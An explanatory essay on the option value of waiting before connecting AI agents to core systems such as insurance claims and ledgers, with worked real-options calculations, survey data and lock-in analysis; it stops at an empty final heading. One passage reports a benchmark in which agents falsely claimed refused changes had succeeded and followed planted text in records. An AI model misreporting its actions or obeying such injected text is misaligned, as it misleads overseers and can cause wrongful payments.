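# The option value of waiting before connecting AI agents to core systems

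## What is being decided, and what waiting means

The option value of waiting is the extra value an investment opportunity has because its owner can postpone the decision. If an opportunity is worth £3 million to a company that can choose when to invest, and £2 million to one that must invest now or never, the option value of waiting is £1 million. Analysts have long applied the idea to mines, factories and patents. It also applies to the decision many organisations now face about whether and when to connect an AI agent to the systems that hold their money and records.

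### Agents and core systems

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The model, usually a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, receives a goal and picks a tool, such as a database search or a payment form. It then uses the result to pick the next tool, and repeats this until it marks the task as finished. Companies can buy such agents ready-made. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already on the market, lists 30 products, 13 of which are enterprise automation platforms.

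A core system is one that an organisation cannot operate without and whose records others rely on. That reliance makes mistakes damaging, because by the time somebody notices a wrong entry, a customer or an auditor may have acted on it.

At an insurer, an agent can read a claim file, check what the policy covers, estimate the loss and order the payment. In a finance department, an agent can match invoices to bank entries and post the result to the general ledger, the master record the company uses to prepare its accounts. A wrong entry there carries through to the tax return and the report to the bank. At a software company, an agent can change production software, the live version that customers use. A bad change can reach every customer within minutes, though engineers can often restore the previous version just as fast.

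### Four levels of access

An agent's level of access is what it may do in a system: read, propose a change, make a change after approval, or make a change alone. For example, on a water damage claim, an agent with read access summarises the file for a claims handler. An agent that may propose changes drafts a settlement of, say, £4,200, and the handler enters that figure or a different one in the claims system. At the next level, the agent enters the payment itself and the handler approves its release. At the top level, the agent makes the payment without anyone's approval.

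Even if the agent is equally accurate in every version, the versions differ in how many of its mistakes become costly errors, meaning mistakes that take effect in the core system and cause a loss. Suppose the agent gets one claim in a hundred wrong, and handlers catch nine in ten of those mistakes. Out of 10,000 claims, 10 wrong payments go out when a handler decides and 100 when the agent pays alone. Those 100 will probably not be random, because an agent can repeat the same misreading of an exclusion clause on every claim that involves the clause, while a handler's misreading affects only the claims that handler decides.

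An agent that acts alone is also the first to report what it did, and its reports are unreliable. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tested 19 models on business work, found 290 rule-breaking runs in which the model made a false statement, most often that a refused change had gone through. Nothing in the statement itself showed that it was false. A handler who enters a payment by hand can see whether the system accepted it. Without the handler, the insurer has to log every tool result outside the model and check the claims system after each reported change, as the benchmark's closing advice in effect recommends.

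Every model in the test also followed at least one piece of misleading text planted in ordinary records such as ticket comments and documents. Claimants write much of the text in claim files. A planted sentence there can lead an agent with payment access to make a payment, whereas an agent that can only propose would produce a bad draft that a handler may throw out.

Requiring a person's approval is only a partial safeguard, because a handler who releases several hundred payments a day is likely to stop reading them closely. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that firms can realistically have a person check everything agents do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The insurer also has a commercial reason to drop approval, since it still pays for a person's time as long as someone looks at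 each claim. Much of the saving therefore comes from letting agents act without approval, which is also the level of access where losses are largest.

### What integration consists of

Signing up for a model is quick. Integration is everything else that has to happen before the agent can do useful work in a core system. It starts with connectors, the software that links the agent to the system. An old claims system may have no suitable interface, in which case somebody has to build one. The next step is to set permissions, which determine which records the agent may open, which fields it may change, up to what amount, and under whose name the log shows the change. Data preparation can take longer than either step. For example, experienced handlers may know that "see note" in a certain field means they should call the broker, and somebody has to write that down before an agent can use it.

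Connecting an agent also involves redesigning the process around it, which means deciding who takes the cases it passes on and who answers for the ones it gets wrong. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the organisations with the largest profits from AI rebuild their workflows rather than simply insert AI into the old ones. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, report a "J-curve" in large American companies, in which profitability dips on the way from no adoption to deep adoption, then rises. They claim only a correlation, but one would expect a dip while a firm is still adapting its habits to the technology.

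Testing has to cover each kind of work the agent will do. In the Era by Eon benchmark, a model's rate of rule-breaking differed widely across seven task categories, so one overall score would have misled a buyer. Testing must also continue after launch. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, lists model changes among the challenges that seven technology leaders see for 2027. Staff also need training, since handlers who used to decide claims must learn the different skill of reviewing an agent's decisions.

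Much of this spending is specific to one agent in one system and has no resale value, so the timing of the decision matters a great deal.

### Commit, pilot or wait

Net present value is a project's gains minus its costs, each discounted to today's value because money next year is worth less than money now. At a rate of 10%, £1.1 million due in a year is worth £1 million today, so a project that costs £1 million now and returns £1.1 million in a year has a net present value of zero. The textbook rule is to go ahead when net present value is positive.

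On its own, the net present value rule treats the decision as now or never. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. ("Real" distinguishes options on investments such as plants and software from options on shares.) An organisation that could connect an agent next year holds such an option, and gives it up by connecting the agent today. A project with a positive net present value can therefore still be worth postponing, if the expected benefit of deciding with better information exceeds the cost of the delay. An organisation can calculate that expected benefit.

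The information must also be able to change the decision. If an insurer would connect the agent no matter what it learned in the meantime, waiting has no option value and only delays the benefits of connecting it.

At any time, an organisation can commit, run a pilot or wait. Committing means paying the full cost of integration and running the agent in the core system. A pilot is a limited trial that costs less than full integration and leaves the decision to commit open. Waiting means spending little or nothing on the connection for now, keeping the decision open, and watching for specific information it has identified.

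An insurer that waits in this sense writes down what information would change its mind. It might want to know whether the next generation of models makes fewer costly errors on a sample of its own past claims, or how the regulator treats the first claims wrongly refused by an agent at another firm. It assigns someone to find out and sets a date to revisit the question. An organisation that refuses has decided against the agent and stops looking. Many boards do neither and just move the item to the next meeting, which has all the disadvantages of waiting and, since nobody is collecting information, very little of the benefit.

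Some theory supports watching first. Yu and colleagues cite work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption is the best course for a transformative technology with uncertain dangers. Each period without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. But those periods are informative only if someone is running agents. A firm that waits relies on the experience of firms that didn't, and it should check how much of that experience it will get to see.

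An organisation can also make a different choice for each level of access. The insurer might commit to an agent that reads claim files, pilot one that proposes settlements, and wait on one that pays them. An organisation that asks only whether to "adopt agents" tends to reach one answer where it needs several.

### How far organisations had got by late 2026

General adoption figures are a poor guide here because they count any use of AI, including a marketing team drafting copy with a chatbot. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use among American businesses at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gives similar official rates for 2025, 20.0% of enterprises in the European Union and 20.2% of firms across the OECD countries, but cautions that AI use "is not automatically evidence of delegated economic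 agency". Among British businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI almost tripled between autumn 2023 and June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics.

Most of this use is some distance from core systems. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American adopters use AI most often in sales and marketing (52%) and least often in functions such as distribution, production and sourcing. Two-thirds of users rely on it only to assist with tasks. Yu and colleagues estimate that 11% of S&P 500 companies had deeply integrated AI into their business processes in 2025, and that another 10% used it in production. They had a language model score the companies' annual filings, so the figures are rough. The figures also cover all kinds of AI. Technology companies made up 67% of the two groups combined.

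The nearest official evidence on agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI in some form. A smaller group of 105 firms received the detailed questions about agents, and their answers correspond roughly to the levels of access. A firm can appear in more than one row.

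| What the firm's agents do | Share of 105 firms | Nearest level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | Read or propose |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Change after approval |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | Change alone, inside limits |
| Start and execute actions with limited human involvement | 2% | Change alone |

The 46% covers any action within predefined rules, which could be as small as routing an email. Sensitive activities such as starting payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes are more relevant to core systems, and no more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents for them, including deployments planned for the coming year. The firms chose to complete a long questionnaire from their regulators, so they may not represent the whole sector.

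European insurers were at an earlier stage when their regulator surveyed them. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Only 84 of the 957 uses they described involved agents, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, and 35 of those 84 concerned back-office work. EIOPA published the results in February 2026, and the insurers' use of AI has probably changed since.

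Commercial surveys give larger numbers. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, compared with 22% at smaller organisations. These figures would include organisations scaling agents in only one business function, such as the coding agents that about two in ten respondents are scaling, so they don't show how many organisations let agents change records that people rely on. Firms do seem to give agents the most freedom in production software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of surveyed firms with autonomous agents allow some live changes without human review or plan to within a year.

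If finance is typical, most organisations use AI or soon will, and many run agents of some kind, but fewer than one in ten had involved an agent in payments or customer outcomes, or planned to. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but most organisations can still decide later.

### The order of the decision

An organisation in that position does best to start by estimating the value of delay, even crudely, because otherwise the decision will depend on who is more nervous. It then separates the costs and consequences it could undo from those it could not, since waiting mainly protects against the irreversible ones. Next, it estimates what it would learn by waiting, both about how much agents improve and about how they fail, and weighs this against the savings it would miss and the ground it would lose to rivals.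 Both estimates are easy to skew towards an answer that somebody already wanted, so the record of earlier enterprise technologies is a useful check. It makes sense to commit in stages only after this work is done, beginning with a pilot for which the organisation has fixed in advance the conditions for going further or stopping.

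## Calculating what waiting is worth

The value of a delay is the difference between what a project is worth if it starts today and what it is worth if it starts later with better information. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) includes this calculation for an imaginary factory simple enough to work out by hand.

### Pindyck's factory

The factory costs $800, makes one widget a year forever and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and then stay there for good. The owner can never get the $800 back, and the discount rate is 10%.

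If the owner builds now, the first widget sells at once for $100. The two possible future prices average $100, so the owner can expect $100 a year from then on, which is worth $1,000 today at 10%. The factory is therefore worth $1,100, and its net present value is $300. By the textbook rule, the owner should build.

Suppose the owner waits a year to see the price. If it rises to $150, the factory will be worth $1,650 and the owner will make $850 by building it. If it falls to $50, the factory will be worth only $550, so the owner will not build and will keep the $800. The two prices are equally likely, so waiting yields an average of $425, which is worth $386 today. Building now is worth $300, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

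An owner who waits loses the $100 from the first widget but saves $72.7 in today's money by paying the $800 a year later, so the delay costs $27.3. Waiting also lets the owner avoid paying $800 for a factory worth $550 if the price falls. That $250 loss has a 50% chance of happening and is a year away, so avoiding it is worth $113.6 today. Subtracting the $27.3 cost of the delay gives the $86.

The rule "invest if net present value is positive" fails here because it leaves out the option to wait. Building now gives up the option to build next year, which is worth $386. Pindyck counts that $386 as part of the cost of building. The full cost is then $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

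This happens only if the owner can invest later and cannot recover the money after investing. If the choice were now or never, $300 would be the right figure and the owner should build. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk. Even if the owner removed the risk by selling future widgets in advance at $100 each, building now would still be worth $300 and waiting would still be better.

Waiting isn't always best, even for this factory. If it cost less than $642, the owner should build now, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. At the original cost of $800, the owner should also build now if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

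### An insurer with a claims agent

In this invented example, an insurer can connect an AI agent that settles claims without human approval. Integration costs $3 million, which the insurer cannot recover. The agent will run until the end of year five, whether it starts now or later, because the insurer plans to replace its claims system then. It settles 200,000 claims a year and saves $15 on each, but each costly error loses the insurer $2,000.

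The insurer doesn't know how often the agent will make costly errors. The rate is either 0.25% or 0.75%, with equal odds, and the insurer will learn which if it waits a year. The discount rate is 10%, and gains arrive at the end of each year.

| Each year | Error rate 0.25% | Error rate 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on 200,000 claims | $3 million | $3 million |
| Number of costly errors | 500 | 1,500 |
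| Losses from costly errors | $1 million | $3 million |
| Gain | $2 million | $0 |

If the insurer commits now, it can expect the average of the two gains, $1 million a year for five years. In today's money, those five annual gains are worth $0.91 million, $0.83 million, $0.75 million, $0.68 million and $0.62 million, or $3.79 million in total. Subtracting the $3 million cost of integration leaves $0.79 million as the value of committing now.

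If the insurer waits, it will know the error rate at the end of year one. If the rate is 0.75%, it leaves the agent unconnected and has lost nothing. If the rate is 0.25%, it pays the $3 million then and gains $2 million at the end of each of years two to five. Those four gains are worth $6.34 million at that point, or $3.34 million after subtracting the $3 million. There is a 50% chance of this outcome, so waiting has an expected value of $1.67 million at the end of year one, or $1.52 million today.

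Waiting a year is therefore worth $1.52 million and committing now is worth $0.79 million, so the option value of waiting is the difference, $0.73 million. The table shows what each choice is worth today at each error rate.

| Choice | Error rate 0.25% | Error rate 0.75% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | $4.58 million | −$3.00 million | $0.79 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | $3.04 million | $0 | $1.52 million |

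By waiting, the insurer gives up about $1.5 million if the agent turns out to be good and avoids losing $3 million if it is bad. Switching off a bad agent would not change this, because at an error rate of 0.75% the savings and losses cancel out, so the insurer has lost its $3 million whether or not the agent keeps running.

The calculation used to explain Pindyck's $86 also applies here. Waiting costs the insurer the first year's expected gain, worth $0.91 million today, but saves it $0.27 million by delaying the integration payment a year, so the net cost is $0.64 million. Waiting avoids a 50% chance of spending $3 million on an agent that earns nothing, which is worth $1.36 million today. Subtracting the net cost from that benefit gives the $0.73 million, apart from rounding.

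Other things equal, the insurer should instead commit now if integration costs less than about $1.67 million, or if the chance of the lower error rate is above 66%.

### If the year may reveal nothing

The example so far assumes that waiting a year is certain to reveal the error rate. In practice, other insurers may not share their results, or their claims may be too different to be informative.

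Suppose the insurer waits a year and learns nothing. It still expects to gain $1 million a year, but only four years remain. Those four gains are worth $3.17 million at the end of year one, so connecting the agent then yields a net $0.17 million, or $0.15 million in today's money. Connecting at the start would have yielded $0.79 million.

Let p be the chance that the year reveals the rate. Waiting is then worth $1.52 million with probability p and $0.15 million otherwise, and it beats committing now if

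1.52p + 0.15(1 − p) > 0.79.

This gives p > 0.64/1.37, or about 47%. The insurer should wait if it thinks it has a 60% chance of finding out, and commit now if it thinks the chance is 30%.

The value of waiting also depends on when the information arrives. If the error rate were certain to become known, but only after two years, waiting for it would be worth $0.82 million. That is barely more than committing now is worth, because waiting a second year would lose another year of gains and leave only three.

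A promise of information can therefore stop an investment that would otherwise go ahead. *News About News* (Drazen and Sakellaris, 1999) shows that investment falls when firms learn that information may arrive sooner. If a regulator announced that it would publish error rates for claims agents next year, an insurer that had put p at 30% might raise it to 80% and postpone its project, even though the agent had not changed.

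The calculation also assumes that the insurer can learn the rate by watching. If it can learn the rate only by having the agent handle the insurer's own claims, p is close to zero for an insurer that waits, and the real alternative to committing is a pilot.

### A rule for values that keep changing

In both examples, one piece of news arrives on one date. The value of most projects changes constantly, and an owner who waits a year may want to wait another. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when to stop waiting in that case.

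In the simplest version of their model, a firm can pay a fixed sunk cost I at any time to receive a project worth V. The value V drifts upwards or downwards at a steady average rate, with random movements around it. The firm should invest as soon as V divided by I reaches

β/(β − 1),

where, in Pindyck's notation,

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and σ is the volatility of V, measured as the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout rate δ is the return investors require on the project minus the expected growth rate of its value. For a project that lasts forever, δ equals the yearly cash flow as a share of the project's value. A firm that waits goes without this cash flow, so δ measures the cost of delay.

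With an interest rate of 4% and a payout of 4%, the terms in r − δ drop out and β is ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At 20% volatility, σ² is 0.04, so β is ½ + √2.25 = 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times its cost. At 40% volatility, β is about 1.37, and the firm should wait until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost. Under the textbook rule, the firm would invest as soon as the project is worth its cost. Neither volatility is extreme, since Pindyck notes that yearly changes in a project's value can easily exceed 20% or 30% in volatile markets.

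A higher payout lowers the ratio because the firm gives up more by waiting. If δ is 8% and volatility is 20%, the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.39 times its cost. The ratio also falls if the opportunity might vanish, for example because a rival takes the market. With the payout back at 4%, a 20% chance each year of losing the opportunity lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.33.

The insurer's expected gains are worth $3.79 million and integration costs $3 million, a ratio of 1.26. At the break-even integration cost of $1.67 million, the ratio is 2.27, which is within the range the formula gives for moderate volatility.

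The match is partly luck. The formula assumes that the opportunity never expires and that its value moves in many small steps, whereas the insurer's agent has a fixed end date and one big unknown. The two-date calculation is a better guide for a real decision about an agent. The formula is mainly useful for showing that a required ratio of 2 or more is not unusual.

The formula also assumes that people can trade an asset whose price moves with the project's value, and agents have no such asset. Pindyck derives the formula the way traders price share options. In the factory example, suppose the owner of the right to build also sells 8.5 borrowed widgets today and must buy them back next year. If the price rises, the right is worth $850 and the widgets cost $1,275. If the price falls, the right is worth nothing and the widgets cost $425. The combined position is worth minus $425 in both cases,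 so it carries no risk and has to earn the risk-free rate. After an $85 fee to the lender of the widgets, the right must be worth $386 today, as before.

This method needs a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, and no traded security follows the error rate of one insurer's claims agent. Pindyck shows that a rule of the same form holds without one, but theory then does not supply the correct discount rate. The insurer's 10% is a judgement, and its board should also see the result at other rates.

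### What gives waiting its value

Uncertainty is a reason to wait only when the information gained by waiting is worth more than the extra return from committing early. Investors make this comparison in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983). Bernanke's 1980 draft of the article turns it into a rule of thumb: an investor should invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next period will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the insurer, the probability is 50% and the expected size is $2.73 million in today's money, which gives $1.36 million. Delay would cost only $0.64 million, so the insurer should wait.

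Under this rule, given what the project earns now, only possible future bad news affects the willingness to invest, a result Bernanke called the "bad news principle." Pindyck's factory example illustrates this. If the price may rise to $300 next year instead of $150, building now is worth $1,050 and waiting is worth $1,136, so the gain from waiting is still $86. If the good price stays at $150 but the bad one is $20 instead of $50, building now is worth $150 and waiting is still worth $386, so the gain from waiting rises to $236.

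*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains why the profits that follow good news cancel out when an owner compares building now with waiting for that news. The owner collects them either way. The only difference comes before the news, when an owner who has built earns whatever the project yields and one who is waiting puts off paying for it.

For the insurer, the chance that the agent is very good even weakens the case for waiting. If the lower error rate were 0.05% instead of 0.25%, committing now would be worth $2.31 million and waiting $2.67 million, so the option value would fall from $0.73 million to $0.36 million. Waiting would protect the insurer against a bad agent as much as before, but it would mean giving up a larger expected gain in the first year. A supplier that emphasizes how good its agent might be therefore gives the insurer a reason to commit sooner.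 Someone who argues for delay has to explain what could go wrong and how the insurer would find out in time.

A large net present value is not enough to justify investing now, either. Bernanke notes that it can be right to go ahead with a project whose net present value is small and positive, and to postpone one whose net present value is arbitrarily large. In the factory example where the price could reach $300, the owner should wait even though building now has a net present value of $1,050. If the price were certain to stay at $75, the factory would be worth only $25 more than its cost, but the owner should build it today.

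Waiting can also be worthwhile when the insurer faces no uncertainty and would learn nothing from the delay, because a later agent can make fewer errors or cost less to integrate. Suppose the insurer knows that an agent connected today will keep an error rate of 0.5%, and that one connected next year will have a lower rate. Waiting is then the better choice if next year's rate is below about 0.445%. It is also better if the rate stays the same but the cost of integration is certain to fall from $3 million to less than $2.3 million.

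The McDonald–Siegel rule includes this effect. If volatility is close to zero and the payout is below the interest rate, the required ratio becomes r/δ. At an interest rate of 4% and a payout of 2%, a firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, even with no uncertainty. Until then, the interest it saves by keeping the money exceeds the cash flow it forgoes. In their 1982 working paper, McDonald and Siegel state that the net present value rule is valid only if the project's value has no variance or is falling infinitely fast. Having no variance is not enough by itself when the value is growing.

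The distinction matters for AI agents because people who want to wait for better models often don't separate the concern that the agent may turn out to be bad from the expectation that next year's agent will be better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, relies on both reasons, since a firm that waits can see how far AI has advanced before it pays. The two reasons need different evidence. For the first, the insurer needs a source that will reveal the error rate. For the second, it needs a forecast of progress and a reason to think that an agent connected today would miss out on that progress.

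Waiting has no value if no information arrives and nothing improves. The insurer would then be choosing between $0.79 million now and $0.15 million later, so waiting a year would cost it $0.64 million. Bernanke makes the same point more generally, arguing that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

Some kinds of uncertainty may encourage investment. *Incomplete Information and Irreversible Investment* (Adams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty about a firm's future productivity, which delays investment, from uncertainty about its current productivity. In the model, the second kind makes firms more willing to invest because unexpectedly high productivity adds more value than unexpectedly low productivity takes away. In the paper's data on Japanese companies, firms in industries with poorer information were less likely to delay investing,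 which fits the model. The insurer is uncertain how well the agent works today, but this still favours waiting because the insurer can find out before it pays.

### When the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the inputs. The insurer has no real basis for saying that two error rates are equally likely, and may have little more for the $2,000 loss per error. In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) found from surveys of chief financial officers that companies' internal forecasts are miscalibrated and that the companies consider them reliable only two years ahead, while the insurer's calculation extends five years.

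The objection is right about the $0.73 million, which should not go in a budget, but the decision doesn't require an exact figure. An insurer that can't say whether its chance of learning the error rate is 60% or 90% still knows that the chance is above 47%. Whether the chance is above or below 47% is also easier to settle than whether "the time is right", because people can ask which firms are running such agents and whether they will share their results.

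McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, examines how much a company loses if it uses a simple rule instead of option theory. One such rule is a hurdle rate, a minimum expected return for every project, which McDonald sets at 20%. Another is to invest only when a project is worth at least 1.5 times its cost. McDonald applied both rules to imaginary projects with many combinations of growth, volatility and discount rate. The rules generally kept at least half of the value of the option to wait, and often as much as 90%.

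Crude rules work well because the exact moment of investment matters less than one would expect. For a project with a 12% discount rate, 30% volatility and no growth, the best moment to invest is when its value reaches 1.63 times its cost. But investing at any ratio between 1.35 and 2.12 keeps at least 90% of the option's value, and the range is even wider for projects where waiting is worth more. Waiting too long also usually loses less value than investing too soon. The worst choice in these examples is to invest as soon as net present value reaches zero.

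Under both of McDonald's rules, the insurer would wait, which is the right decision. Committing now has an expected return of 19.9%, just below the 20% hurdle, and a ratio of value to cost of 1.26, well below 1.5. However, the hurdle rate gives the right answer only by luck. If the agent saved $15.10 per claim instead of $15, the expected return would be 20.8% and the insurer would commit under that rule, although waiting would still be worth about $0.7 million more than committing.

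For agents, the main weakness of a fixed hurdle is that it does not reflect what the insurer will learn by waiting. The project returns 19.9% whether the chance of discovering the error rate is 90% or zero. A 20% hurdle leads the insurer to wait in both cases, but when the chance is zero, waiting is a mistake that costs it $0.64 million. McDonald's projects change in value continuously, so a firm that waits always sees something new. News about agents comes from separate events, such as a new model or a regulator's ruling, and there may be long gaps between them.

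The reply also fails if the hurdle rate equals the cost of capital, the return that a company's lenders and shareholders require. The company is then using the net present value rule again and loses the whole value of the option. This may be common, since a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) found that most organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate.

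Other evidence suggests companies do add a margin. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, surveyed the finance chiefs of 127 American companies in 2003. The average hurdle rate was 14.8%, about half of which was a premium over the cost of capital. They link the premium to the option to wait, which supports McDonald's guess that companies arrive at sensible rules without the theory. But they mostly mean waiting for a better project to come along when managers are scarce, rather than waiting to learn more about the project at hand.

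Gormsen and Huber (2025) find a smaller margin in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*. In their data, which come from companies' conference calls with analysts, hurdle rates average three percentage points above the cost of capital. If the insurer's cost of capital is 10%, a typical company in its place would have a hurdle rate of 13%. An agent with an expected return of 19.9% would easily clear that, so the company would commit a year too early. Most companies in the data also change their hurdle rates less than once every five years, and five years is how long the insurer's agent would run.

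A high hurdle causes the opposite mistake when there is little uncertainty. In McDonald's tests, the 20% hurdle did worst when volatility was low, because it held back projects that should have gone ahead. An agent that only reads and summarises claim files can be one of these low-volatility projects. Its savings are modest and easy to predict, and few of its mistakes become costly errors. If it returns 15% and the cost of capital is 10%, waiting for 20% means losing those savings.

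McDonald also finds that a hurdle rate can lead to large errors if managers ignore the chance that the opportunity will suddenly become worthless, because they keep waiting for something that may disappear. With a 20% yearly chance of this, the 1.5 rule kept only 20% of the option's value in the worst case. An insurer could face a similar loss if it spends two years preparing for one supplier's agent and the supplier then withdraws it.

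McDonald is also unsure about investments that make later ones possible. The insurer's first agent might need a connector to the claims system that a second and third agent could reuse at almost no cost. A high hurdle applied to the first agent alone would then delay all three. The insurer can add the later agents' value to the first agent's, but only if it would actually connect them. McDonald warns that managers may overstate these gains by assuming that every follow-up project will be profitable.

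## Sorting what can be undone from what cannot

In the insurer's calculation, none of the $3 million spent on integration can be recovered. This overstates the loss for most integrations, because some of the work can be reused. But a few steps cost more to reverse than to take, and for those the calculation understates the loss.

### Undoing an integration, part by part

An organisation that drops an agent can often recover its old way of working or its money, but not both. An engineer can revoke an agent's access to the claims system in minutes, but the money spent on the connector is lost unless other software can use the connector. The times below are rough judgements for a mid-sized insurer.

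| Part of the integration | Time to go back | Main cost of going back | What keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors and permissions | Minutes | Very little | The connector, if another agent can use it |
| Data migration | Hours at first, months later | Converting newer records back | Cleaned-up data |
| Redesigned process | Weeks or months | Retraining, a backlog of cases | Written-down rules |
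| Dismissed staff, lost skills | Months or years | Recruitment and training | Almost nothing |
| Contract | The notice period | Remaining fees, exit penalties | Sometimes unused credit |
| Harm to customers or records | Sometimes never | Compensation, corrections, legal fees | Nothing |

Data migration is easy to reverse only at the start. If the insurer converts ten years of claim notes into a form the agent can read, it can return to the old copy on the first day without converting anything back. But handlers add notes every day, so after three months someone has to convert three months of notes back. Keeping both copies current avoids that work but requires running two systems.

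Employers can withdraw job cuts if they notice the mistake early. Commonwealth Bank of Australia did so in August 2025, weeks after announcing that an AI voice bot would replace 45 call-centre jobs. But if an insurer changes its mind after a year, its best claims handlers will be working elsewhere.

Skills can fade even if all the staff stay. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors found a growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the drop. Still, it is a warning for an insurer that plans to fall back on handlers who have spent a year approving an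 agent's decisions.

Harm to customers is the hardest to undo. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim six months late, with interest, but the claimant may have sold the car by then. Wrong records also spread. If an agent wrongly marks a customer as a suspected fraudster and other insurers copy the mark from a shared database, correcting the original leaves the copies in place.

Two agents with very different levels of access can cost about the same to disconnect. For example, an agent that reads claim files needs much the same connector as one that pays claims. But the harm they can leave behind differs.

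### How switching costs become lock-in

Even an insurer that is happy with its agent may want to change supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economics of switching costs, which stop customers from moving when another supplier becomes better or cheaper, and let the existing supplier charge more.

Suppose moving to another supplier's agent would cost the insurer $600,000, and the claims system is due for replacement in three years. The agent will settle 600,000 claims in that time. Ignoring discounting, the supplier can raise its price by almost $1 a claim before leaving becomes worthwhile. That would take $200,000 a year out of the $2 million the insurer gains from a good agent.

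Suppliers know how much a captive customer is worth, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer find that this early competition can adequately replace later competition, and is sometimes fiercer. A locked-in customer may therefore pay a fair price overall, paying less at the start and more later. But it gets the low early price only if it negotiates before signing. At that point, an insurer should agree with the supplier on prices and exit assistance for all five years.

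Being stuck with one good model developer may matter less than it sounds. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55 when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and three other leading models had 53. With scores that close, a customer loses little quality by staying with one developer, though it can lose a great deal by staying with one old model.

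### How agents lock their owners in

Much of the work of switching models is revising text, such as the prompt, the written instructions a model receives with each task. A prompt for settling claims fills up with corrections for mistakes that one model tends to make, such as "a broker's estimate is not an invoice". A different model makes different mistakes, so some of the old corrections become useless and the team has to write new ones. Tests also become specific to one model. If a team has spent a year collecting cases its model got wrong, those cases test that model well but leave gaps when used to test any other.

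An agent platform, the supplier's software for running agents and storing their work, can also be hard to leave. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that in a year it would shut down its Assistants API, which many companies had used to build agents. It published a migration guide but offered no automatic tool for moving stored conversations to the replacement.

Stored memory makes an agent harder to replace each month. The agent may keep notes between tasks, for example that a certain repair shop lists tax separately. As these notes make it more useful, the insurer comes to depend on it more, without anyone having decided to accept that. A new agent may be able to read the notes, but someone first has to check which of them are true.

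Suppliers also retire models, which forces customers to switch. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, 16 months later. At that pace, an agent that runs for five years would have to change models three or four times. If retesting the agent and rewriting its prompts costs $150,000 each time, the insurer would pay about $110,000 a year to keep it working.

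Open connection standards reduce some of the work of switching agents. Anthropic published the best known, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted it. An insurer that builds one connector to the standard can attach any agent that supports it. But two models may not use the connector equally well. One may search for the policy before estimating a loss while another estimates first, so the insurer still has to repeat its tests when it changes models.

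The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. They have to give at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The Act covers hosted software as well as rented servers, so it should apply to most hosted agent platforms.

The right to export covers the customer's own data and the data generated by its use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets, which may include the code that steers the agent. Providers can also still charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. An insurer in Paris could leave with its claim records and logs, but would still have to pay for new prompts, new tests and perhaps the rest of the contract.

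### Integration debt

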